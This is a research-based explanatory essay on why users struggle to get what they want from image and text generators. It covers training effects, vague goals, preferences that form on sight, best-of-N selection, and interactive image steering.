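Training captions can also affect what users can successfully request. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained small models on pictures of coloured shapes, with captions such as "a red circle behind a blue triangle". They then removed information from the captions without changing the pictures. Prompting quickly became less reliable as the captions became less informative. When the captions never named a concept, the models could not properly separate it from the others, even though it was in the pictures. A parent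 who asks for something that captions rarely mention, such as an empty upper right corner, may run into this problem however clearly they write.

### Training on what people prefer

Chat models start as *base models*, which learn to predict large amounts of text. Most then go through preference training, in which people compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the language model to score highly on the reward model without moving too far from the base model.

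Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrows outputs because raters like familiar text. They write the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the answer does the job, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the base model gives it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers. The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and is based on which answer in each pair got the higher rating for helpfulness. It was 0.57 when one base model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another.

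When several answers are equally good, a model trained to the optimum gives each one a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$ and $\beta$ is the penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose a base model opens a retirement toast in one of three equally good ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If $\gamma$ is 3, these become 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The third opening almost disappears, even though one writer in ten might have wanted it and no rater disliked it.

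The evidence for a positive $\alpha$ is good, but its meaning is less certain. Equally correct answers can differ in usefulness, and familiar wording may be easier to read. The estimates also use the average probability per token, so they don't give the value of $\gamma$ for any product.

Disagreement between raters has a similar effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that preference training vastly over-represents the majority when people's preferences conflict. Suppose 60% of raters prefer warm toasts and 40% prefer dry ones. In the usual model of preferences, training multiplies the odds of a warm toast by $(60/40)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially wrote both kinds equally often would write a warm toast about 98% of the time.

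A user can still ask for a dry toast, but strong one-sided training may weaken the model's response to that request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three language models toward one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also got worse at answering from the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. Mostly they no longer recognised which answer matched the requested view, and few of the failures were refusals. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default in place. The experiments were deliberately lopsided, while commercial models train on many goals at once, so the results show that such a loss can happen but not how common it is.

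Researchers also dispute how uniform chat models have become. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models that should have picked evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues more broadly that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that its comparison was too easy because it compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time, for example, resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Under a stricter comparison, they still found some extra similarity, but changing the prompt reliably increased variety, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

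*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) agrees that preference training has reduced variety, but adds that some models, on some datasets, vary more than the human writing they should match. It also reports that further fine-tuning on examples can correct either too little or too much variety. It therefore seems fairly certain that preference training reduces variety, but the size of the reduction probably differs a lot from model to model.

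### Different words for the same thing

Even a user who decides to state a detail has to find words that the model will connect with the right thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) asked people to name objects in five areas related to computer applications. Two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. A system that recognised only its designer's favourite word would fail on 80 to 90% of attempts in many common situations. They proposed accepting as many aliases as possible, which could improve success several times over.

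Language models have largely solved the problem in that form, since they accept "lamp", "lantern" or "light". But people still mean different things by the same words, so a model has to work out what each user means. "Cosy light" may mean a yellow lamp to the parent and candles to the people who wrote the captions. Words the model has never learned are a worse problem. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes how image models fall back on stock pictures when a prompt contains something outside their training data, and notes that vague prompts also make these pictures more likely.

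People communicate better with each other than with a model because they agree on words as they talk. Brennan (1996) observes in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* that word choice varies a great deal between conversations but little within one, as partners settle on a shared way of seeing what they are discussing and mark it by using the same term. Someone typing a first short prompt has no such agreement with the model.

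### How far better instruction following helps

If a model follows each stated detail with probability $q$, and the parent states $k$ of the ten details, the chance of getting all ten right is $q^k \times 0.8^{10-k}$. With five stated details and $q = 0.9$, that is about 19%. Even if the model followed every stated detail ($q = 1$), the chance would be only 33%.

Models can be less likely to meet each requirement when a prompt states many at once, so stating all ten details may not be enough. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using 60 requirements across three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. When a prompt stated a single requirement, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 79.7%. If GPT-4o's misses were independent, at most about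 5% of its outputs would satisfy all 19. Some requirements conflicted, but many of those met less often had no obvious conflict with the others. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones should cope with longer lists.

Better defaults also help to some extent. In 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement at least 98% of the time without being told about it. They did much better on formatting (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%). The reasoning model o3-mini reached 44.7% overall, ahead of Llama. Better defaults work well when nearly everyone wants the same thing, but they can't settle matters of taste. If 80% of parents want the girl in the middle and 20% want her at the left, any single default disappoints at least 20% of them, and the model can do better only if it has information about the particular parent.

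Defaults can also get worse when a developer replaces a model, so users may lose a default they rely on even if they don't change their prompts. When Yang and colleagues moved prompts from GPT-4o's May 2024 version to its August version, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt had not asked for that. Across all the updates they studied, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

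Castro and colleagues' model understates how hard prompting is for users. It assumes that users know their own preference, which someone with an unformed goal does not. It also assumes that they know the AI's defaults and can therefore tell which details are worth stating. Professional developers seem to be poor at this. Models met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues collected from existing prompts even when those requirements were left out, so the developers had specified many things they would have got anyway.

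The defaults for a poster are easy to discover. The parent can generate one from a short prompt, see the blue light, and write the next prompt with that in mind. A developer of a travel adviser has a harder job, because one good itinerary doesn't show that the model doesn't mention visas. The developer may only discover the omission when a customer books a trip to a country that requires a visa.

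## What people can and cannot say about their goals

A parent ordering a poster may be sure that it should show a cello, have only a vague idea of the style, and never have thought about the paper size.

### Three gaps in the gulf of envisioning

The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a first intention and a prompt that will produce a good result. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into three gaps.

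The *capability gap* is not knowing what the task should be. A human writer asked to "summarise these two pages in one" would still have to decide what to emphasise and what to drop. The parent who asks for a poster may not have decided whether people need to read it from across a corridor. They may also not know whether the model can write the date correctly, or whether it is safer to leave a space and add the date later. Being good at the task doesn't always help, because people struggle to explain things they do without thinking, such as making a peanut butter sandwich.

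The *instruction gap* is not knowing how to tell the model what you want. The parent has now decided on the empty corner and needs a phrase for it. A friend would understand "leave some space at the top right", but an image model might put stars there. Small changes in wording can change the output a lot, so it is hard to predict which phrase will work.

The *intentionality gap* is not knowing what output to expect. People who paint a poster make dozens of decisions along the way, and those decisions give them a standard for judging the result. The parent who typed one line has no such standard, so they can see that the blue poster is good, but not whether the model could do better, or how. This differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which comes from a machine that displays its state badly, because the parent can see the whole poster but has nothing to compare it with.

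People also tend to fixate on the first solution they see, and Subramonyam and colleagues suspect that the effect is stronger in people who have thought less about what they want. The parent might spend six rounds adjusting the blue light without considering a poster with no stage.

Subramonyam and colleagues built their theory of the three gaps from cognitive psychology and used it to examine existing tools, but they did not test it on people writing prompts. They cite a study of still-life drawing in which artists who first handled and rearranged the objects produced work that experts rated as better and more original. That fits the theory, but better artists may simply enjoy exploring more. Planning also takes effort, and Subramonyam and colleagues accept that someone who only needs a satisfactory result may do well enough by stating the goal and using whatever the model produces.

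### How non-experts write prompts

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of ordinary people writing prompts. The researchers gave ten people without AI expertise a prototype tool for building a chatbot on GPT-3. Participants had to improve a bot that talks a cook through a recipe, using only edits to its plain-English instructions.

Participants chatted with the bot until something went wrong, changed the prompt, and moved on once the problem disappeared, although the tool let them test a change on several conversations. They also generalised too readily, taking one success as proof that a fix worked and one failure as proof that the bot couldn't do something.

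Many of the participants' habits came from talking to people. They were polite to the bot, and they preferred telling it what to do over showing it examples, although examples often worked better with GPT-3. These habits make sense with a human assistant, who will usually keep following an instruction after understanding it once. The study included only ten people and one old model, so it can show that such habits exist but not how common they are.

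A larger experiment suggests that people have trouble not only with testing outputs but also with working out how to change a prompt when the output is wrong. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning programmers at three academic institutions, who wrote and edited prompts for code. The participants struggled even though the problems matched their skill level and a program automatically checked whether the resulting code was correct.

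Some of these habits have since faded. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. A language model labelled the prompts and the researchers checked the labels. Polite or sociable wording fell from 16.2% of requests to 10.9%. Among requests for a task, the share that named the action, such as "translate" or "summarise", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Follow-up messages such as "try again" account for part of that drop, but the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Sentence fragments and pasted material with no instruction rose from about 8% of requests to 17%.

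Šekrst and Karlić interpret this as growing trust in the model's ability to work out what people mean. Their data cannot rule out a change in who uses ChatGPT as another explanation. They found the opposite trend in a preliminary sample from an online community that discusses prompting techniques.

A prompt can leave out the verb and still describe the result in detail. A parent who types "school concert poster, cellist at left, yellow lamp" names no action but specifies more than one who types "please make me a poster". People may be dropping words that a modern model doesn't need, and the study doesn't measure how fully they describe the result they want.

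### What the user knows about each detail

The same parent can be clear about one detail and lost on another, so it makes sense to choose a method detail by detail.

| What the user knows | Example on the poster | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Can state the detail | The girl sits at the left | The user types it, or gives it in reply to a clarifying question. |
| Knows it but has no words for it | The exact glow of the lamp | The user supplies a reference image, a sketch or another structured control. |
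| Will recognise it only on sight | The style of drawing | The model shows several candidates, and the user picks one and revises it. |
| Does not know that it matters | The printer trims the edges | The model infers it from files or general knowledge, or raises it with the user. |

Users often leave out details they could easily have typed, and in conversation this usually works. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe how speakers rely on *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they know they share. They also keep checking that they understand each other well enough for their purpose, using signals such as a nod, an "okay" or a puzzled look. A speaker can therefore start with something short and let the listener ask about the rest, which often takes the two of them less effort than one perfect sentence would.

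If a parent asks the school's art teacher for a concert poster, neither needs to mention leaving a corner empty, because both know that the office stamps the date there. An image model has never seen the school's posters, and it produces a finished picture even when the request might have puzzled the teacher. *Beyond Prompts* (2024) observes that people have less trouble conveying their intent to each other than to a generative model, and attributes this to active listening, clarification questions and feedback. A chat assistant that can read old conversations and files has some of the missing background. But common ground also requires each side to know what the other knows, and the user may not know which files the assistant has taken into account.

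Details that the user knows but can't put into words are a different problem, because asking about them doesn't help. If a model asks "What kind of yellow?", the parent may only be able to say "warm", though they could answer immediately by pointing at a photograph of their kitchen lamp. Participants in the *OnomaCompass* study had the same trouble describing surface textures.

### Preferences that form on sight

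Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. If so, the way someone asks can change the answer, and a user who sees a poster and says "that one" may have formed the preference only on seeing it.

Slovic's main evidence is a series of experiments with gambles, one of them in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave players an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave them a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. His explanation is that a price is a sum of money, so setting one draws attention to the sum a player could win,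 whereas choosing draws attention to the odds.

Another of his examples is closer to interface design. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Choosing between two posters is like the first task and setting a slider is like the second, so the same parent might get a different poster depending on which control the software provides.

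These experiments didn't involve posters, and Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. A parent who has always pictured the girl at the left probably has a firm preference about her position. Slovic's account is more plausible for the drawing style, which the parent has never thought about. His account also implies that showing candidates can shape the goal as well as reveal it. A parent who is satisfied with one poster might have been equally satisfied with another if the model had shown different candidates. Slovic reports a similar worry from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, that doctors who explain treatment options help to construct their patients' preferences. MacLean wanted doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient.

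Design research treats it as normal for goals to change during the work. In a 1992 talk, Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, described a designer as someone who "sees", "moves" and "sees" again. *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a chapter from his earlier work, explains that a design has more variables than anyone can represent in advance. Each move therefore tends to have consequences the designer didn't intend, which is why the designer has to look again. Schön called these consequences "back-talk", and the designer responds to them by reconsidering the problem as well as the solution. As he told Bennett (1996), in *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, there is no direct path from the designer's intention to the outcome.

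Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, recorded this happening. They asked nine industrial designers with at least five years' experience to think aloud for two and a half hours while designing a litter system for a new Dutch train. After 26 minutes, one of them thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then remembered that the train already had a waste system, its toilets, and asked for information about them. He was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the rails, and decided to change that too. He went on to design a container that sucked in litter and compressed it, and judges gave his concept the highest creativity score.

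He couldn't have stated that goal at the start of the session, however he was asked, because he didn't have it yet. He learned that the toilets mattered only when an idea for the bins led him to ask about them. All nine designers also noticed at some point that newspapers, which made up 40% of the bins' contents, could go in a separate holder, and this changed how they saw the task. Dorst and Cross conclude that in creative design the problem and the solution develop together.

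People don't always learn what matters from seeing a result, though. The parent can look at the poster without realising that the printer will cut off the bottom of the cello. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest tools designed around what a type of task usually requires, which would prompt users for missing details with questions such as "who is your audience?". Such a tool could ask the parent how they plan to print the poster.

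### Whether practice or better models will remove the difficulty

An obvious objection is that all this describes a passing phase. People will learn to prompt, and models will learn to understand them.

Practice probably helps less than one would expect. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed 139,535 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers separated each opening request into the task and the phrasing around it, such as "please" or "can you". Among regular users, new kinds of task kept appearing at a steady rate, but phrasing settled into two to four patterns within about five sessions. After 20 sessions, the fitted curves give about 14 kinds of task and between three and four kinds of phrasing. Users also did not converge on the same phrasing, which they might have done if practice were leading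 everyone to what works best.

These logs show that heavy use alone doesn't keep people experimenting with their phrasing. A new model can start them again, since users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing more. The logs don't show whether the phrasing people settled on worked badly. The words around a request matter less than the details in it, and people may have stopped experimenting because they were getting what they wanted.

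Slovic's review suggests what effective practice would require. Economists tried for years to eliminate the inconsistent choices about gambles by raising the stakes and explaining the task more carefully. They finally succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Everyday prompting has plenty of repetition, but the feedback is poor when users don't notice what went wrong. Even with years of practice at forming goals, the designers in the train study changed theirs halfway through.

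The case for better models is stronger because they can make sense of fragments that would have confused GPT-3, which narrows the instruction gap, and may know about things the user hasn't thought of, such as printers that trim edges. Two surveys from 2026 still predict difficulties. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) says that writing effective prompts can challenge even experienced users, and Ziems and colleagues say that even as models improve, people are still unsure what they can do and face complex outputs. These are judgements rather than measurements, so repeating the 2023 chatbot study with a current model would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

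Better models will probably help least where the user has not yet formed a preference. A stronger model can produce better posters and better questions about them, but it can't identify the parent's favourite drawing style if the parent doesn't have one yet.

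## Generating several candidates and choosing among them

A parent who can't describe a drawing style may still recognise the right one on sight, so one approach is to generate several posters and let the parent pick. The model generates N outputs for the same request, and a person or a program compares them and keeps the best. This is known as *best-of-N* selection. The model may then generate new outputs that resemble the chosen one.

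### How many draws a match takes

In the example of the poster with ten unstated details, a single draw gets all ten right about 11% of the time. If $p$ is the chance that one draw matches and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ draws matches is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A set of four posters contains a match a little over 36% of the time, and a set of twenty does 90% of the time. With thirty open details instead of ten, $p$ falls to about 0.12%, so twenty posters contain a match only about 2% of the time, and reaching 90% would take more than 1,800.

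Selection works much better when a near match is enough. On average, one poster has eight of the ten details right, the best of four has 9.2, and the best of twenty has 9.9. Even with thirty open details, the best of twenty has nearly 28 right, which is enough for a parent who will accept two wrong details.

These figures hold only if every detail varies from one draw to the next, and some details hardly vary. Suppose the model draws a yellow lamp in only 1% of posters, while the other nine details each come out right 80% of the time. The chance that twenty draws include a full match is then less than 3%. If the parent types "yellow lamp" and the model draws one every time, the chance rises to 94%. So it helps to state the details that the model rarely gets right by itself and to leave the more variable ones to selection.

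### When the candidates come out alike

Language models often repeat themselves even when a request allows many different answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The study, which covers 14 language models, also explains why raising the temperature helps less than expected.

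A token is valid if some acceptable answer continues from it. In a typical ranking of possible next tokens, a few valid ones have most of the probability, and the rest are scattered far down the list among invalid ones. A higher temperature shifts probability from the top of the list to everything below, so invalid tokens become more likely along with the neglected valid ones. Cutting off the bottom of the list removes both.

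The losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a safe cutoff keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of twenty points, only about 12% of the acceptable texts remain reachable. Larger models did only slightly better on this test.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a result by Liu that also traces the cause to what the model has learned rather than to how a program samples from it. After preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. Many of those questions have one right answer, which makes the result less worrying.

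Metaphors have no right answer, but when Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Among the 617 responses with just one metaphor, the share was 85.1%, so the chance that four picked at random would all use a river is more than 50%. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so responses on other subjects should vary more.

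Another 132 responses offered several metaphors at once. Of the 37 comparisons in the whole collection, 26 never appeared in a response with a single metaphor. At least the five models that produced most of these lists could generate the rarer comparisons, but sampling one metaphor at a time didn't bring them out.

This suggests asking for a list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *verbalized sampling*, which also asks for probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A program then picks one of the five at random, weighted by those probabilities. A user who wants to choose can read all five instead.

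Asking several models helps less than one might hope. *Artificial Hivemind* pooled answers from 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average, though Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the study gives no baseline for this figure.

Image services commonly show four to eight pictures per prompt, and independent draws often make these redundant. Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, choose the set as a whole. Their program starts many candidates and looks for the $K$ that maximise

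$$\sum_i u_i + \lambda \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}$$

Here $u_i$ is how well picture $i$ fits the prompt, $b_{ij}$ is how different pictures $i$ and $j$ look, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to variety. Suppose posters A and B both score 0.9 for fit but differ by only 0.1, while poster C scores 0.7 and differs from each of them by 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, A and B together score 1.9, while A and C score 2.2, so the parent sees A and C.

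Finishing 64 pictures to show four would waste a lot of computing, so the program drops candidates early, based on rough previews of the finished pictures. With 20 generation steps, halving the candidates at each step until four remain takes 184 runs of the image network instead of 1,280. The resulting sets were more varied and of higher quality than sets of independent draws made with the same amount of computing.

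Variety helps only when the candidates vary in ways the user cares about, though. A program that measures visual difference may return four pictures that differ only in curtain colour when the parent wanted to compare four drawing styles.

### Selection by the user and selection by a judge

Many systems leave the choice to a program, usually a *reward model* or another model acting as judge. The judge compares the candidates with the prompt alone, without access to the parent's goal. If the prompt never mentions a lamp, the judge can favour the poster with the yellow one only by luck. A judge can therefore help with a missing detail only if the user asked for it. On unstated details it may even do harm if it learned from raters who prefer the usual choice.

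*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a judge helps with stated requirements. The judge was ImageReward, a model that scores how well a picture matches its prompt and how much people would like it. Separate software then checked whether the chosen picture had the right number of objects or the right spatial arrangement.

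| | Counting, one image | Counting, best of 8 | Position, one image | Position, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 40.0 | 73.8 | 6.0 | 14.0 |

Generating eight images takes eight times as much computing as generating one. With that extra computing, the older model improved a great deal at counting but barely at position.

These gains are well below what the formula for independent draws predicts. If every position prompt had the same 5% chance on each draw and the judge never erred, eight draws would have raised the older model's score to about 34. One reason for the shortfall is that successes cluster on certain prompts. In a separate run, Gourabathina and colleagues generated eight images from each of 553 prompts. For 310 of those prompts, all eight images passed or all eight failed, so no judge could have made a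 difference. Another reason is that the judge makes mistakes. Replacing ImageReward with a general vision-language model raised the older model's overall best-of-eight score from 56.3 to 60.6.

So a better judge will sometimes pick a good picture that a weaker one misses, but it can't pick one that isn't among the eight. A parent who wants an arrangement the model rarely produces needs another way to get it.

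Programs can also select among images before they are finished. Gourabathina and colleagues propose TrailMix, which runs four unfinished images at once, previews each one, copies the promising ones and discards the rest. On the older model, it matched the overall score of best-of-eight with 42% fewer runs of the image network. On average, only about two of the four starting points survived to the end, so the finished pictures may look alike. That would be a drawback for a parent who wants a real choice, but not for a program that needs only one picture.

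Code is a partial exception to the rule that a judge has only the prompt to work from. If the user supplies tests, these contain part of the goal, and a program can run every candidate against them. A candidate that passes may still fail requirements the user forgot to test.

### Steering by picking images

Vafa and colleagues have users refine an image through repeated choices, a method they call *image steering*. The user types one prompt and gets one image. The system then shows two variations of it, and the user picks one or keeps the current image. The next two variations start from the image the user chose. The user doesn't have to reword the prompt, and the experiment didn't allow it.

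The variations come from changing the noise that the image started from. The *latent vector* $z$ is the list of numbers that holds this noise. The system mixes it with fresh noise $\epsilon$:

$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{s^2+(1-s)^2}}$$

The step size $s$ controls how much the new image can differ from the old one. At $s = 0.1$, the new noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the old. At $s = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.71, and at $s = 1$, none of the old noise remains. The denominator keeps the spread of the noise values the same. Without it, the mixture would not resemble the noise that the model learned to turn into images.

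The step size $s$ is hard to choose. Small steps give the user two nearly identical candidates to choose between, while large ones lose what the user has already found. Vafa and colleagues have the system learn the step sizes by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and repeats those that lead to higher reward. Bentley (2025) calls this technique Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering in a thesis on the same work, *The Steerability of Generative Models*.

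Training this way on real people would be slow and expensive, so a *simulated user* made the choices. This program had a hidden goal image and always picked the option closest to it, as measured by the similarity score DreamSim. The system chose one of ten step sizes, from 0.1 to 1.0, for each of four rounds. The 10,000 possible sequences were too many to compare directly, so the system kept a separate record for each step size in each round, 40 in all.

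Each training episode ran as follows:

1. For every size in every round, the system drew a random guess at its value, centred on the average reward so far. The guesses varied widely for sizes it had seldom tried and little for those it had tried often.
2. In each round, it used the size with the highest guess.
3. The simulated user made its four choices.
4. The system measured how much closer the last image was to the goal than the first, and added that reward to the records of the four sizes it had used.

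This way of guessing, called Thompson sampling, tries neglected options without wasting many episodes on bad ones. Training took 60,000 episodes. The learned step sizes don't depend on the goal image, so the system can use them when a person's goal is unknown.

In the test, 500 people recruited online tried to reproduce a goal image by rewriting prompts, picking variations with random steps, or picking variations with learned steps. Each person got five images, including the first. Some goal images came from ordinary captions and others from descriptions of geometric tile patterns, which are hard to put into words.

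| | Ordinary captions: last image closer than first | Average gain | Tile patterns: last image closer than first | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Picking images | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Picking images, learned steps | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

Learned steps raised DreamSim similarity more than twice as much as text did. On ordinary captions, the advantage of learned steps over text is clear, but the advantage of picking without them is less certain, since 62.0% and 54.7% have standard errors of 4.9 and 3.6 points.

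The comparison also favours picking in two ways. First, people who picked could keep an image they liked, whereas people who rewrote a prompt got a new image every time, and their last attempt counted even if an earlier one was better. Second, DreamSim both guided the simulated user in training and scored the final images. Real people made the choices in the test, which makes this less of a problem, but human ratings of the final images would have been stronger evidence.

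All three groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old and fairly small model that Vafa and colleagues chose because it is open and quick to run. Newer models follow text better, so rewriting would probably do better against image steering today. But two variations per round is a strict limit, and the researchers expect larger gains from showing more. Image steering also needs access to the latent vector, which most commercial image services don't provide.

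### Learning from every choice

Picking a variation and generating new ones from it is a much older method than text-to-image models. In the 1980s, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that displayed branching figures he called biomorphs. A person chose one, and the program drew a new generation of slightly altered copies. Researchers call this *interactive evolution*. Like image steering, its simplest form stores only the current favourite, not the options the user rejected along the way.

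*Preferential Bayesian optimization* keeps every choice and uses them together to estimate what the user likes. It assigns each image $x$ an unknown score $f(x)$ for how well it satisfies the user. When the system shows several images, it assumes that the user picks image $w$ with probability

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{f(w)}}{\sum_j e^{f(j)}}$$

The user usually picks the better image, but not always, and makes more mistakes when the images are close.

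To see how one update works, suppose the parent either likes warm light, with scores of 0 for blue, 1 for white and 2 for yellow, or likes cool light, with the scores reversed. The system starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance. It shows a blue poster and a white one, and the parent picks white. A parent who likes warm light would pick white with probability $e^1/(e^0+e^1)$, or 0.73, and one who likes cool light would do so with probability 0.27. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the parent likes warm light rises from 50% to 73%.

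The expected score of a yellow poster has now risen from 1 to 1.46, even though the system hasn't shown one. A common rule for choosing what to show next is to take the option with the largest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it would beat the best one so far, counting zero when it would be worse. White scores 1 either way, so yellow has an expected improvement of 0.73 and blue 0.27, and the system shows yellow next.

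Real systems replace the two possible tastes with a *Gaussian process*, which covers a continuous range of scoring functions and assumes that similar images tend to have similar scores. The update works the same way.

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiBO, a system for people who have already got as close to the image they want as prompts will take them. It shows four images per round for up to 50 rounds, and the user can pick more than one. MultiBO varies the images by stretching, shifting and bending features inside Stable Diffusion XL, so that at most a few dozen numbers describe each variation. Searching all possible images would require far too many choices from the user. New candidates lie between the best image so far and the one with the highest expected improvement, with some random changes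 added.

Thirty volunteers then judged which final images came closest to the target. MultiBO had a win rate of 70.8%. The runner-up, at 31.8%, was the same system with a program in place of the person. The program could compare every candidate directly with the target using LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual difference. Even on LPIPS, the person's choices gave a better result, 0.55 against 0.59, where lower is better. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people notice things LPIPS doesn't capture and shift their attention between the whole picture and particular details.

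They also report that two other methods optimised too hard for a judge's score. These methods adjusted images to maximise an aesthetic rating, and produced very poor pictures with very high ratings.

### Fatigue, fixation and long candidates

Fifty rounds of four images means looking at 200 pictures. At 15 seconds a round, that takes over twelve minutes, which may be reasonable for a book cover but not for most school posters.

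Showing more images per round may shorten the process, since one pick from a larger set can give the system more information, but Rajagopalan and colleagues found a limit. The final LPIPS distance was 0.68 with pairs, 0.55 with four images, 0.54 with six and 0.64 with ten. They attribute the worse result at ten to people choosing less reliably when they have too much to compare. Four or six images seems sensible, though the best number surely depends on how much the images differ. The comparison doesn't separate overload within a round from tiredness over a session, and interactive evolution can suffer from both.

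The method also stops making progress when the candidates seem equally good or equally bad. A forced choice between two equally wrong posters is nearly random, but the system still treats it as evidence about the parent's taste. A "neither" button or a way to return to the prompt would help.

Fixation, the tendency to stick with the first solution one sees, is harder to notice because the user may be content with the result. A loop that makes every new candidate from the last one can strengthen this tendency, since small variations on a picture of a stage will mostly show a stage too. Starting from a deliberately varied set, or making large changes early on, should reduce the problem. Neither the image steering study nor the MultiBO study could reveal much about fixation, because their participants worked toward a fixed target image.

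Long texts take longer to compare than images. A person can compare four posters in a few seconds, but someone who reads 240 words a minute needs almost 27 minutes to read eight drafts of 800 words each. By the eighth draft, they may have forgotten what they liked in the second. Choosing early, while the candidates are still short, saves time. A writer can pick from eight opening sentences or eight outlines and ask for a full draft based on only the best one.

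Code is harder still, because two programs can look equally sensible and differ only on an input that nobody has tried. Without tests, a user choosing among the Codex paper's eight prime-number programs would have to read them to find the correct ones. When candidates differ visibly, as in the layout of a web page, the user can choose by looking at the running results. When the differences are hidden, a tool could run all the candidates on the same inputs and show the user only the cases where their outputs differ.

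## Revising the prompt or the output over several turns

Suppose the parent's latest poster correctly shows the girl at the left under a yellow lamp, but she looks about six and should be a teenager. The parent can rewrite the prompt and generate a new poster, reply "make her older" in the same conversation, or have the model edit the existing poster.

| | What carries over | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
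| Rewriting the prompt and starting afresh | The words of the prompt, and the seed if the user can fix it | Any unstated detail may change, including ones the user liked. |
| Asking for a change in conversation | Every earlier message, including the model's own answers | The model may build on a wrong guess it made earlier. |
| Editing the output in place | The output itself | The model may alter parts that nobody mentioned, and these changes add up. |

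### Do later prompts beat earlier ones?

In the copying study by Vafa and colleagues, raters judged people's fifth and last picture closer to the target than their first 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. The rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon-flash. In the headline version of the study, the average rate was within the margin of error of 50%.

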